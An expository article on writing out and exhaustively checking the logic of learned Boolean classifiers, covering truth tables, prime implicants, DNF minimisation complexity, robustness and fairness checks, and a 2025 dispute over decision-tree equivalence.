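# Writing Out and Exhaustively Checking the Logic of Learned Boolean Classifiers

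## What does it mean to write out a learned classifier's logic and check it?

A Boolean classifier is a rule that takes a fixed number of yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no answer. Many trained models have this form or come close to it, such as a spam filter that looks for certain words, a credit model that works from ticked boxes, or a neural network that takes black-and-white pixels as input. Training produces numbers, such as weights and thresholds, and those are usually all an engineer has. But such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so a finite list of which inputs get a yes and which get a no describes its whole behaviour.

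Logic lets us write that list as a formula, which is often much shorter. With the formula, and sometimes without it, a person or a program can answer a question for every input the model could receive, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The difference matters most where one wrong answer could have serious consequences, as in an aircraft's collision-avoidance rule or a monitor that decides when to interrupt a language model.

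### One neuron, written out

A Boolean function is a rule that gives 0 or 1 for every assignment of 0 or 1 to its $n$ inputs. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, start from a neuron small enough to treat completely. It has three inputs, A, B and C, and a step activation, which means that it outputs 1 ("fires") exactly when

$$1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52$$

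and outputs 0 otherwise. Any function of this type, a weighted sum held against a threshold, is a threshold function. Three inputs have $2^3 = 8$ possible assignments, and the truth table lists all eight with their outputs. The last column counts how many of the three conditions "A is 1", "B is 1" and "C is 0" hold.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
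| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron fires exactly when at least two of A, B and not-C are true, so it computes their majority vote. The largest sum with output 0 is 0.10 and the smallest with output 1 is 0.95, so any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95 gives the same truth table. The whole-number rule $A + B - C \ge 1$ also gives the same eight outputs. Adding 1 to both sides gives $A + B + (1 - C) \ge 2$, which confirms the majority vote because $1 - C$ is not-C. Two training runs that end with different weights or thresholds may therefore have produced the same function, and if so, one check of that function covers both.

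The rest of the vocabulary is quick to introduce on this example. A literal is an input variable or its negation, such as A or ¬C. A term is an AND (written ∧) of literals, and a clause is an OR (written ∨) of literals. Disjunctive normal form, or DNF, is an OR of terms; conjunctive normal form, or CNF, is an AND of clauses. Every truth table with at least one 1 in it converts to DNF mechanically: for each row with output 1, write the term that fits that row alone, then join the terms with OR. The neuron has four such rows:

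$$(\lnot A \land B \land \lnot C) \lor (A \land \lnot B \land \lnot C) \lor (A \land B \land \lnot C) \lor (A \land B \land C)$$

That is correct but clumsy, because shorter terms are enough. We can find them by looking for implicants. An implicant is a term such that the function is 1 whenever all the term's literals hold. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if any literal is removed.

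Begin with single literals. A alone does not force a 1, because the row 101 (A = 1, B = 0, C = 1) has output 0. B fails at 011. ¬A, ¬B and ¬C all fail at 000, and C fails at 001. So no single literal is an implicant. There are twelve terms with two literals, each covering two rows. A ∧ B covers 110 and 111, A ∧ ¬C covers 100 and 110, and B ∧ ¬C covers 010 and 110, and all of these rows have output 1. The other nine terms each set at least one variable against firing. Such a term secures at most one of the two votes that the majority needs, and the variable it leaves free can withhold the other. Terms with three literals add nothing new, since each of the four that force a 1 contains one of the shorter implicants and so has a literal to spare. The neuron has exactly three prime implicants, and their OR is the whole function:

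$$(A \land B) \lor (A \land \lnot C) \lor (B \land \lnot C)$$

Logicians call the OR of all prime implicants the Blake canonical form. Each function has exactly one. Here it has six literals, compared with twelve in the row-by-row version. The same function in CNF is (A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C).

A circuit is a less restrictive way to write a function. It is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates in which one gate's output can feed several others, so each intermediate result only has to be written once. Shi and colleagues write the neuron as [¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B], which is 1 when C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or when all three are 1. This is neither DNF nor CNF, because it has an OR inside an AND inside another OR. Circuits are the natural form for a whole network, because replacing each neuron with gates that compute its function, and connecting those gates as the network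 connects its neurons, produces a circuit for the network.

### From real features to bits

Features such as age and income must be converted to bits before a Boolean classifier can use them. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, check classifiers on data about credit, income, law students and criminal justice, and convert the features with two standard codes. A one-hot code represents a feature with $m$ possible values by $m$ bits, exactly one of which is 1. Housing status, with the values own, rent and rent-free, becomes 100, 010 or 001. A thermometer code gives a numeric feature one bit for each cut-off, and the bit is 1 if the value reaches the cut-off. With cut-offs at 30, 50 and 65, an age of 55 becomes 110.

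The thermometer code loses information. Ages 51 and 64 become the same input, so the classifier cannot treat them differently even if it should. Anything proved about the bits therefore holds for whole brackets of people. Kresse and colleagues divide each numeric feature into at most 20 brackets, and into only 5 for one dataset with more features than the others.

Both codes also leave some bit patterns without a meaning. The age pattern 010 would describe someone who is at least 50 and under 30, and the housing pattern 110 would describe someone who both owns and rents the same home. The Boolean function still has an output for these patterns, since a truth table has a row for every combination, but no training example specified what that output should be. A checker that ignores the codes can therefore report a violation that no real applicant could trigger. It will not miss a real violation,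 because it considers all the real inputs too. To avoid the false alarms, Kresse and colleagues require both inputs in each query to be "well-formed", meaning that their bits obey the codes.

The condition can greatly reduce the number of inputs to check. For example, a classifier with three numeric features of 20 bits each and four categorical features with five values each has 80 input bits, and so about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ bit patterns. But a 20-bit thermometer code has only 21 legal settings, so there are $21^3 \times 5^4 = 5{,}788{,}125$ real inputs, and a laptop can check all of them. The condition doesn't reduce the number for black-and-white images, because every pattern of pixels is a possible image.

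### Properties one might want to prove

A property here is a statement about a classifier that must hold for every input, or for every pair of inputs. The simplest has the form "whenever P holds, the output is 1", for some condition P on the inputs. For the neuron, the property holds if P is "A and B are both 1", because the two rows that meet this condition, 110 and 111, both have output 1. If P is weakened to "A is 1", the property fails, because 101 has output 0. When P is a term, as in these examples, the property means that P is an implicant. This is easy to check from the Blake form, because P is an implicant exactly when it contains all the literals of some prime implicant. Properties that require an output of 0 can be checked the same way on the negated function.

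A classifier is monotone in a feature if switching that feature on can change the output in only one direction. It is increasing in A if switching A from 0 to 1, with the other inputs fixed, never changes the output from 1 to 0. A bank might want a classifier to be increasing in income, and an engineer might want one to be increasing in a smoke sensor's signal. To check whether the neuron is increasing in A, we go through the four settings of B and C. When A switches on, the output goes from 0 to 1 at 00, stays at 0 at 01, stays at 1 at 10, and goes from 0 to 1 at 11, so the neuron is increasing in A. The same check shows that it is decreasing in C. Shi and colleagues applied this check to a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found that for most pixels, switching the pixel on could change the output in only one direction.

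Shi and colleagues define the robustness of an input as the smallest number of bit flips that changes the classifier's output, or infinity if the output never changes. For the neuron, the input 110 has robustness 2, because flipping any single bit leaves the output at 1, while flipping both A and B gives 000, where the output is 0. The input 001, at which none of the three conditions holds, also has robustness 2. The other six inputs have robustness 1, so the average over all eight is 1.25.

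Any useful classifier must change its answer under some single-bit flip, because a series of such flips can turn any input into any other, and a function that never changes under one flip is constant. A sensible robustness property therefore has to allow a decision boundary somewhere. It can apply only to particular inputs, or it can require stability only where the classifier is confident, as Kresse and colleagues do. Their models have a block of output bits for each class and predict the class whose block has the most 1s. Confidence is that block's share of all the 1s. The property requires two inputs to get the same label if their categorical features agree, their numeric features are within a set number of steps of each other, and the confidence on one of them exceeds a chosen level.

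Fairness also compares two inputs, but here they differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender or ethnicity. Suppose that C records membership of a protected group and that an output of 1 means a loan. The strict version of the property requires that two applicants with the same A and B always get the same answer. The neuron violates it, because an applicant with A = 1 and B = 0 gets the loan if C is 0 and is refused if C is 1. The same happens with A = 0 and B = 1. We can also see this from the formula, because a function depends on a variable exactly when that variable appears in some prime implicant, and ¬C appears in two of the three. Fairness is a property of pairs because showing unequal treatment requires two rows of the truth table.

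### What samples miss

A table with eight rows can be checked in full without sampling. Suppose instead that a classifier has 60 inputs and is correct except that one particular setting of $k$ of its bits makes it approve something it should refuse. The flaw is easy to see in the classifier's formula, which is the intended function OR one term with $k$ literals, but it affects only a tiny share of the inputs. Each literal halves the set of inputs that satisfy the term, so a uniformly random input triggers the flaw with probability $2^{-k}$.

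The chance that $N$ independent random tests all miss the exception is $(1 - 2^{-k})^N$, or roughly $e^{-N/2^k}$. For $k = 20$, a million tests miss it about 39% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one hit requires around 3.1 million tests, which is feasible. For $k = 40$, the same 95% chance requires about 3.3 trillion tests, and a billion tests have less than one chance in a thousand of finding the exception.

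Cleverer testing does not help much if the tester can only run the classifier and look at its answers. An input that matches 39 of the 40 literals gets the same normal answer as one that matches 20, so the answers don't show whether the tester is getting closer to the trigger. Even a tester who knew which 40 bits mattered might have to try all $2^{40}$ settings to find it. Someone who has the formula can look for the bad term in a list. A term with $k$ literals covers $2^{n-k}$ inputs, so exhaustive reasoning is powerful because it can handle large blocks of inputs at once.

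An exception this rare may hardly matter if it is triggered only by accident. When failures are independent of anyone's intentions, $N$ tests without a failure justify about 95% confidence that the failure rate on similar inputs is below $3/N$, which is enough for many purposes. But a person who knows the trigger can supply it every time, and then the failure rate on random inputs doesn't measure how often the harm occurs.

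Sampling from realistic data can also miss errors. Shi and colleagues examined a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 by 16 pixels and reached 98.74% accuracy on its test set. For one test image of a zero, they computed the smallest set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer, and found that it contained only three. If those three pixels are white, the network answers "zero" whatever the other 253 pixels are. They then filled in the other pixels to look like a one, and the network still classified the image as a zero. One in eight random images has those three pixels white. The accuracy score did not reveal the error because test sets consist of ordinary handwriting. Testing on random noise would not have revealed it either, because noise has no right answer to compare with the network's.

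### The cost of trying every input

The most direct proof is to run the classifier on every possible input. Speed limits how many inputs can be checked this way. A processor core can apply one logical operation to 64 bits at once, so it can evaluate a gate on 64 different inputs in one step. At three billion steps per second, a circuit of 200 gates can be evaluated on roughly a billion inputs per second. The table uses that rate for one core and also shows a million such cores working in parallel.

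| Inputs | Assignments | One core | A million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| 40 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 18 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 37 years | 19 minutes |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years | 40 million years |

Each additional input doubles the number of settings to check, so a million times more hardware can handle only about 20 more inputs. Checking every setting of 40 inputs takes minutes, while 60 inputs require a serious computing project. Checking 100 inputs is infeasible for any plausible processor speed or circuit size. The digit images above have 256 pixels and about $10^{77}$ possible settings.

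Properties of pairs can take more computation to check. A classifier with 30 input bits has $2^{60}$ ordered pairs of inputs, so a naive check of a pair property falls in the third row of the table instead of the first. The property often reduces the number of pairs. If fairness concerns a single sensitive bit, each input is compared only with the input that differs in that bit, which leaves $2^{29}$ pairs. Beyond a few dozen free bits, however, enumeration is infeasible, and we have to reason about many inputs at once. We can do this by converting the function into a form that makes such questions quick to answer, or by using a SAT solver, a program that searches for an input satisfying a formula or proves that none exists.

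### Easy to refute, hard to confirm

Computer scientists describe how hard these checks can get using two classes of yes/no questions, NP and coNP. A question is in NP if every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can verify quickly. "Does any input break this property?" is in NP because the evidence is the offending input, and verifying it takes one run of the classifier, or two if the property compares a pair of inputs. A question is in coNP if every "no" has such evidence. "Does the property hold for every input?" is in coNP because one counterexample proves the "no", but nobody knows a form of evidence for the "yes" that is always short. The hardest problems in each class are called "complete", meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for the whole class.

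Checking robustness is one of these hardest problems. Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether changing a given answer takes at least a given number of flips is coNP-complete. If a function of $N$ variables is not constant, $N$ flips are always enough to change its answer somewhere, so asking whether it takes at least $N + 1$ is the same as asking whether the function is constant. Adding one new variable to any DNF as an extra term gives a function that is 1 whenever the new variable is 1, so this function is constant only if the original DNF is always 1. Deciding whether a DNF is always 1 is a standard coNP-complete problem.

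Nobody has proved that a "complete" problem has no fast method. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, was still open in late November 2026 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). Most researchers expect that P does not equal NP, and the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96%.

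A stronger belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It held that every method for 3-SAT, the problem of finding an input that satisfies a CNF whose clauses have three literals each, needs time $2^{cn}$ on $n$ variables, for some fixed $c > 0$. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a refutation, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, found independently by an AI model and formalized in the proof checker Lean. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's method also counts the solutions and runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

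None of this changes the numbers in the table. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the new method does anything other than exhaustive search. For the version that attains the stated bound, the variables and clauses must number at least $2^{131071}$, far more than any computer's memory could hold.

Completeness describes the worst case over all functions, and particular models can be far easier to check. For a single neuron, the difficulty depends on the property. A positive weight guarantees that the neuron is increasing in that input, so checking monotonicity only requires looking at the weight's sign. To measure robustness, we can sort the inputs by how far flipping each one moves the sum towards the other side of the threshold, then flip them in that order, largest first, and count the flips until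 the answer changes. Both checks are practical for a neuron with a million inputs. Strict fairness is harder to check. The sensitive bit matters if some setting of the other inputs brings the sum close enough to the threshold for that bit to change which side it falls on. Finding such a setting means finding a subset of the weights whose total is in a narrow range. Shi and colleagues note that deciding whether a neuron ignores one of its inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

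## How long can the shortest OR of ANDs be, and how hard is it to find?

Each term in a DNF covers a whole block of inputs, so a DNF can describe a classifier with hundreds of input variables if it has few enough terms to store and read. Some functions, including one that a single neuron can compute, have no DNF that short. Where a short DNF exists, finding the shortest one appears to be harder than any problem in NP or coNP.

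### The Quine-McCluskey method

In the 1950s, the philosopher Willard Quine devised the standard exact method and the engineer Edward McCluskey extended it. The method first finds all the prime implicants, then chooses the fewest that together cover every row of the truth table with output 1. Considering only prime implicants is enough because we can drop literals from any other implicant until it is prime, and the shortened term still covers all the same rows.

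Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, give a function of four inputs on which the second stage has a real choice to make. Call the inputs A, B, C and D. The function is 1 on eight rows, sorted here by how many 1s they contain. (The paper's own list of rows has misprints. These are the rows that its terms cover.)

| Number of 1s | Rows with output 1 |
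|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 |
| 1 | 0001, 1000 |
| 2 | 0101, 1010 |
| 3 | 0111, 1110 |
| 4 | 1111 |

Two rows merge if they differ in exactly one bit, so only rows in neighbouring groups need comparing. Rows 0000 and 0001 differ only in D, so they merge into the pattern 000–, where the dash means D can be 0 or 1. This pattern is the term ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C. Comparing all neighbouring groups produces eight patterns.

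| Pattern | Term | Rows it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 000– | ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C | 0000, 0001 |
| 10–0 | A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬D | 1000, 1010 |
| 111– | A ∧ B ∧ C | 1110, 1111 |
| 01–1 | ¬A ∧ B ∧ D | 0101, 0111 |
| –000 | ¬B ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬D | 0000, 1000 |
| 1–10 | A ∧ C ∧ ¬D | 1010, 1110 |
| –111 | B ∧ C ∧ D | 0111, 1111 |
| 0–01 | ¬A ∧ ¬C ∧ D | 0001, 0101 |

The next step is to merge any two patterns that have their dashes in the same place and differ in exactly one other bit. Each merged pattern would cover four rows. Here the only patterns with matching dashes are pairs such as 000– and 111–, which differ in all three other bits, so nothing merges and the first stage ends. The prime implicants are the patterns that never merged into a larger one, which here are all eight.

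In the second stage, we check which terms cover each row. If only one prime implicant covers some row, it is essential and has to be in the answer. This function has no essential prime implicants, because two cover each row. Each term covers two rows, so eight rows need at least four terms, and four are enough only if no two of them share a row. Suppose we pick 000–. We can't cover row 1000 with –000, which would cover 0000 again, so we use 10–0. That term also covers 1010, so we have to cover 1110 with 111–. That covers 1111 as well, so we have to cover 0111 with 01–1, which also covers 0101, the last row. If we start with –000 instead, the same reasoning forces the other four terms. The function therefore has exactly two smallest DNFs, one made of the terms in the top half of the table and the other of those in the bottom half.

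The Blake canonical form is unique and contains all eight terms. It is twice as long as either smallest DNF but more useful for checking properties, because a condition P forces a 1 exactly when some term in the form has all its literals in P. A smallest DNF may have no such term even when P forces a 1. For example, B ∧ C ∧ D forces a 1, but none of the four terms in the top half of the table has all its literals in B ∧ C ∧ D. Covering every row where B, C and D are 1 takes two of those terms together.

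### Functions with no short DNF

Parity is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. If a term leaves out a variable, flipping that variable keeps the term true but changes the parity, so the term also covers a row with output 0 and is not an implicant. Every term must therefore include all $n$ variables, so it covers only one row. Half of the $2^n$ rows have output 1, so parity needs $2^{n-1}$ terms.

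No function of $n$ inputs needs more than $2^{n-1}$ terms. We can split any truth table into $2^{n-1}$ pairs of rows that differ only in the first input, and each pair needs at most one term.

A single neuron can't compute parity of two or more inputs, but it can compute majority for odd $n$ if every input has weight 1 and the threshold is $m = (n+1)/2$. An implicant of majority must contain at least $m$ un-negated inputs, since otherwise setting all the remaining inputs to 0 would make the output 0. The prime implicants are therefore the ANDs of exactly $m$ un-negated inputs, one for each subset of that size.

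All of these terms are necessary. For each subset, some term must cover the row in which the subset's inputs are 1 and all the others are 0. That term can't contain any un-negated input from outside the subset, so it must contain the whole subset to have $m$ un-negated inputs. It then can't cover the corresponding row for a different subset. Majority therefore needs one term per subset, and its smallest DNF is the same as its Blake form.

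| Inputs | Terms for parity | Terms for majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 462 |
| 21 | 1,048,576 | 352,716 |
| 41 | 1.1 trillion | 269 billion |

A neuron that takes a majority vote of 21 inputs has 21 equal weights and a threshold, but its smallest DNF has 352,716 terms of 11 literals each. Its smallest CNF is just as large, because the negation of a majority vote is a majority vote on the negated inputs. An ordered decision diagram, covered in the next section, needs only 41 nodes for the parity of 21 inputs and 121 for the majority.

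The same argument shows that the Blake form of any single neuron is also its smallest DNF, so the second stage of Quine-McCluskey is unnecessary. The length of this DNF depends on the weights. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the neuron compares the binary number formed by its inputs with the threshold, and the DNF has at most $n$ terms.

A formula that is short in CNF can also become very long in DNF. Consider an AND of $k$ clauses on separate variables:

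$$(a_1 \lor b_1) \land (a_2 \lor b_2) \land \dots \land (a_k \lor b_k)$$

Every implicant must contain $a_i$ or $b_i$ for each $i$, since otherwise setting both to 0 would make that clause false. Each prime implicant contains exactly one input from each clause, so there are $2^k$ of them, and the smallest DNF needs them all for the same reason as in majority. With 20 clauses, the CNF has 40 literals and the smallest DNF has 1,048,576 terms. Negating the formula gives a function with a short DNF and a very long CNF.

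The Blake form can be much longer still. Suppose that $n$ is divisible by 3, and take the function that is 1 when at least a third and at most two thirds of the inputs are 1. A term with $n/3$ plain inputs and $n/3$ negated ones guarantees this. It is prime, because dropping any literal allows the number of 1s to leave the range. The number of these terms is

$$\frac{n!}{\left((n/3)!\right)^3} \approx 0.83 \cdot \frac{3^n}{n}$$

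In 1978, Ashok Chandra and George Markowsky gave an upper bound proportional to $3^n/\sqrt{n}$ on the number of prime implicants of any function. No prime implicant can contain all the literals of another, and a set of terms with this property can be no larger than the set of all terms with $k$ literals, for some $k$. There are $\binom{n}{k} 2^k$ such terms, which is largest when $k$ is about two thirds of $n$. For 30 inputs, the function above has 5.6 trillion prime implicants, and no function has more than 31.5 trillion. The smallest DNF for any function of 30 inputs has at most 537 million terms, so listing every prime implicant can produce a formula over 10,000 times longer than necessary.

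These examples have a lot of structure, but functions without any are nearly as bad. For a random function, whose truth table is a series of coin flips, a lower bound by Kuznetsov and an upper bound that Nicholas Pippenger published in 2003 put the typical smallest DNF, for large $n$, between 1 and about 1.54 times

$$\frac{2^n}{\log_2 n \cdot \log_2 \log_2 n}$$

terms. The divisor grows extremely slowly and is only about 15.5 at 64 inputs. Trained classifiers are not random functions, so this says little about any particular model. It does mean that a short DNF is a special property, which a classifier must get from its training data or from the way it was built.

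### Replacing OR with XOR

Parity is long in DNF because OR is a poor way to express it. XOR, written ⊕, is 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1, and with it parity is simply $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_n$. Every Boolean function can be expressed as an XOR of terms without negations, where the constant 1 also counts as a term. The rules are those of ordinary polynomials, except that $x \cdot x = x$ and two identical terms cancel. The neuron from the previous section, which fires when at least two of A, B and ¬C hold, becomes

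$$A \oplus B \oplus AB \oplus AC \oplus BC$$

Each function has exactly one such polynomial, which makes some checks trivial. The output is never 1 only if the polynomial has no terms, and it is always 1 only if the polynomial is the constant 1. To test whether a condition P forces the output to be 1, we substitute the values that P fixes, cancel, and check whether only the constant 1 remains.

The drawback is that negating inputs can make the polynomial very long. "All inputs are 0" is a single term in DNF, but as a polynomial it is the product $(1 \oplus x_1)(1 \oplus x_2) \cdots (1 \oplus x_n)$. With two inputs this multiplies out to $1 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_1x_2$, and with $n$ inputs it has $2^n$ terms, one for every subset of the inputs. At 21 inputs that is over two million. Allowing negated inputs would shorten this example, but then a function could have several polynomials,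 and the easy checks would no longer work. Neither OR nor XOR gives the shorter form for every function.

### Why the smallest DNF is hard to find

Suppose we have a DNF and want to know whether *there is* a DNF with at most $k$ terms that agrees with it *for every* input. This question has two layers, "is there" and "for every". An NP question has only the "is there" layer, and a coNP question has only the "for every" layer. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ consists of questions with an "is there" layer followed by a "for every" layer, where the objects in both are short and the final check is quick. It belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level adds one more layer. Equivalently, $\Sigma_2^p$ is the class of questions that would be in NP if a perfect SAT solver could answer any query instantly.

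Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that minimising a DNF is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class. To see roughly why, we can start with any question of the form "Is there a setting of the variables X that makes a DNF φ true for every setting of the variables Y?" We turn this into a problem of covering all the rows of a truth table. For each variable $x$ in X, we must pick either the term $x$ or the term $\lnot x$. Picking $\lnot x$ covers every row except those where $x$ is 1, so it amounts to setting $x$ to 1. After these picks, the uncovered rows are exactly those where X has the chosen setting. Adding φ covers them all only if φ is true there for every setting of Y, so a cover of this kind exists exactly when the answer is yes. A full proof also has to force one pick per variable and turn the covering problem into a question about DNF length.

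The problem becomes easier if the input is a complete truth table. The table has $2^n$ entries, so checking a proposed DNF against every row takes little time relative to the size of the input. The "for every" layer therefore adds little work, and the problem is in NP. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, give a short proof that it is NP-complete. Masek had proved this in the 1970s but did not publish the proof. The short proof starts from a version of set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element. Each element becomes a row, and each set becomes a term that covers the rows of its elements. The number of input variables grows only logarithmically with the number of elements, which keeps the truth table small.

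The second stage of Quine-McCluskey is a set-cover problem, so it can be hard even after the first stage has listed every prime implicant. A common greedy shortcut repeatedly adds the prime implicant that covers the most uncovered rows. The result has at most about $n$ times as many terms as necessary. Allender and colleagues construct functions for which the greedy result is too long by a factor proportional to $n$.

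A DNF that is somewhat longer than necessary is still correct, so a safety check rarely needs the shortest one. The lower bounds for parity and majority are a more serious obstacle, because they hold no matter how much computing time is available.

### Which questions a DNF answers quickly

A short DNF makes some properties easy to check and leaves others as hard as before. The table compares an arbitrary DNF with the Blake form. "Fast" means the time grows modestly with the length of the form, and a Blake form may be extremely long.

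| Question | Any DNF | Blake form |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output ever 1? | Fast | Fast |
| Does condition P force a 0? | Fast | Fast |
| Is the output always 1? | coNP-complete | Fast |
| Does condition P force a 1? | coNP-complete | Fast |
| Do two forms give the same function? | coNP-complete | Fast |
| On how many inputs is the output 1? | Hard | Hard |

The output is 1 on some row if at least one term does not contain both a variable and its negation. Condition P forces a 0 if it contradicts every term, which we can check one term at a time. P forces a 1 if the terms together cover every row that satisfies P. Checking terms one at a time isn't enough here, because no single term has to cover all of those rows. Counting the rows where the output is 1 is hard because terms overlap, so adding up the rows that each term covers counts some rows more than once.

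Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when it outputs 1. A DNF makes it easy to prove that the alarm stays silent whenever a condition P holds, but it may be very hard to prove that the alarm always sounds when P holds. A CNF has the opposite strengths. If we have short DNFs for both the function and its negation, both proofs are easy, because P forces an output of 1 exactly when it contradicts every term in the negation's DNF.

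### The dispute over decision trees

A decision tree provides both of these DNFs. It tests one input at a time, follows the branch for each answer and stops at a leaf that gives the output. Each path from the root to a leaf is a term. The OR of the paths that end in 1 is a DNF for the function, and the OR of those that end in 0 is a DNF for its negation. In 2025 two groups of researchers disagreed about whether it makes sense to minimise these DNFs.

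*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) starts by observing that different trees can compute the same function. For example, a tree for $X_1 \land X_2$ can test either input first. If $X_1$ is missing and $X_2$ is 0, someone following the tree that tests $X_1$ first gets stuck at the root, although the answer must be 0. Gini importance, a common measure of how much each input matters, is twice as high for one input as for the other, and which input ranks higher depends on which is tested first.

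They converted each tree to a smallest DNF with Quine-McCluskey, once for output 1 and once for output 0, and treated trees with the same resulting DNFs as the same classifier. They applied this to all trees of depth 3 or less whose training score was close to the best possible. The table gives averages over five divisions of each dataset. A split is trivial if it is the last on its path and both of its leaves give the same output.

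| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without trivial splits | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting an offer) | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast tumours) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Even after removing trivial splits, about 40% to 61% of the trees were duplicates. The DNFs also helped with missing data. When each yes/no feature had a 50% chance of being missing, McTavish and colleagues could use them to give a definite prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as by following the tree from its root.

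One of Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's two objections to the method was that it can take exponential time, even on a small tree. Their example is a tree that tests the inputs in pairs. If both inputs in a pair are 0, the output is 0. If exactly one is 1, the output is 1. If both are 1, the tree goes on to the next pair, and after $r$ pairs one last input determines the output. Each pair adds six nodes, so the tree has $6r+3$ nodes for its $2r+1$ inputs.

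To count the prime implicants, let $a$ and $b$ be the first pair and let $T$ be any prime implicant of the rest of the tree. Then $a \land T$ forces the output to be 1, because the pair gives a 1 if $b$ is 0 and $T$ ensures a 1 if $b$ is 1. The same is true of $b \land T$. Each pair therefore doubles the number of prime implicants and adds two more, $a \land \lnot b$ and $\lnot a \land b$. Starting from the single prime implicant of the last input, this gives $3 \cdot 2^r - 2$, which matches every count that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report. Only $2r+1$ of the tree's paths end in 1, so a DNF with $2r+1$ terms exists, but Quine-McCluskey has to go through exponentially many prime implicants to find a DNF that short.

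They timed the implementation that their opponents had used, from the Python library SymPy, and also their own simple program for listing prime implicants.

| Pairs | Tree nodes | Prime implicants for output 1 | SymPy's Quine-McCluskey | Listing prime implicants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 22 | 0.13 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 5 | 33 | 94 | 40 seconds | 0.84 seconds |
| 6 | 39 | 190 | 46 minutes | 11 seconds |
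| 7 | 45 | 382 | stopped after 42 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| 9 | 57 | 1,534 | not run | 18 hours |

A list of 1,534 terms is very short, so the 18-hour run time is mainly due to slow code. Better software would extend the table by many rows, but not to 200 pairs, where a tree of 1,203 nodes has more than $2^{200}$ prime implicants.

The other objection concerned correctness. The comparison works only if equivalent trees lead to the same smallest DNF, but a function can have more than one smallest DNF, like the four-input example above. McTavish and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the prime implicants and requiring the program to choose between equally short covers in the same way every time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev replied that programming languages often don't guarantee such consistency. An inconsistent choice could make equivalent trees look different, but it could never make inequivalent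 trees look equivalent, so the counts above would only miss some duplicates. A simple remedy is to skip the second stage and compare the Blake forms.

Their main result is that none of this is necessary, because an algorithm can answer the same questions directly from the tree in polynomial time. A condition conflicts with a path if they fix the same input to different values.

- To test whether P forces a given output, check that P conflicts with every path that ends in a different output. This also handles missing data, with the known values as P.
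- To find one prime implicant, start with a condition that forces the output and try removing each literal in turn, putting it back if the output is no longer certain.
- To test whether two trees are equivalent, compare every path in one with every path in the other. If two paths end in different outputs and don't conflict, some input satisfies both and the trees disagree on it. If there is no such pair, the trees are equivalent.

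On the tree with 200 pairs, the first test took 5 milliseconds, finding one prime implicant took 1.7 seconds, and comparing the tree with a copy that had one leaf changed took 3.7 seconds. With 1,000 pairs and 6,003 nodes, the same three computations took 0.13 seconds, 3.7 minutes and 7.8 minutes, all in Python on a laptop. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev note that Hans Zantema described a polynomial-time equivalence test for trees with two classes in an unpublished 1998 report.

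McTavish and colleagues had answered part of this before the critique appeared in September 2025. An August version of their paper includes a linear-time method for handling missing data. It follows both branches whenever a test needs a missing value, and gives a prediction if all the leaves reached agree. In the same version, they explain that they mainly aimed to study equivalent trees, and accept that minimisation may be impractical for large trees. They also sent the critics detailed comments, and reported checking SymPy's code and results to make sure its choices were consistent. The critics replied that this is still not a formal guarantee.

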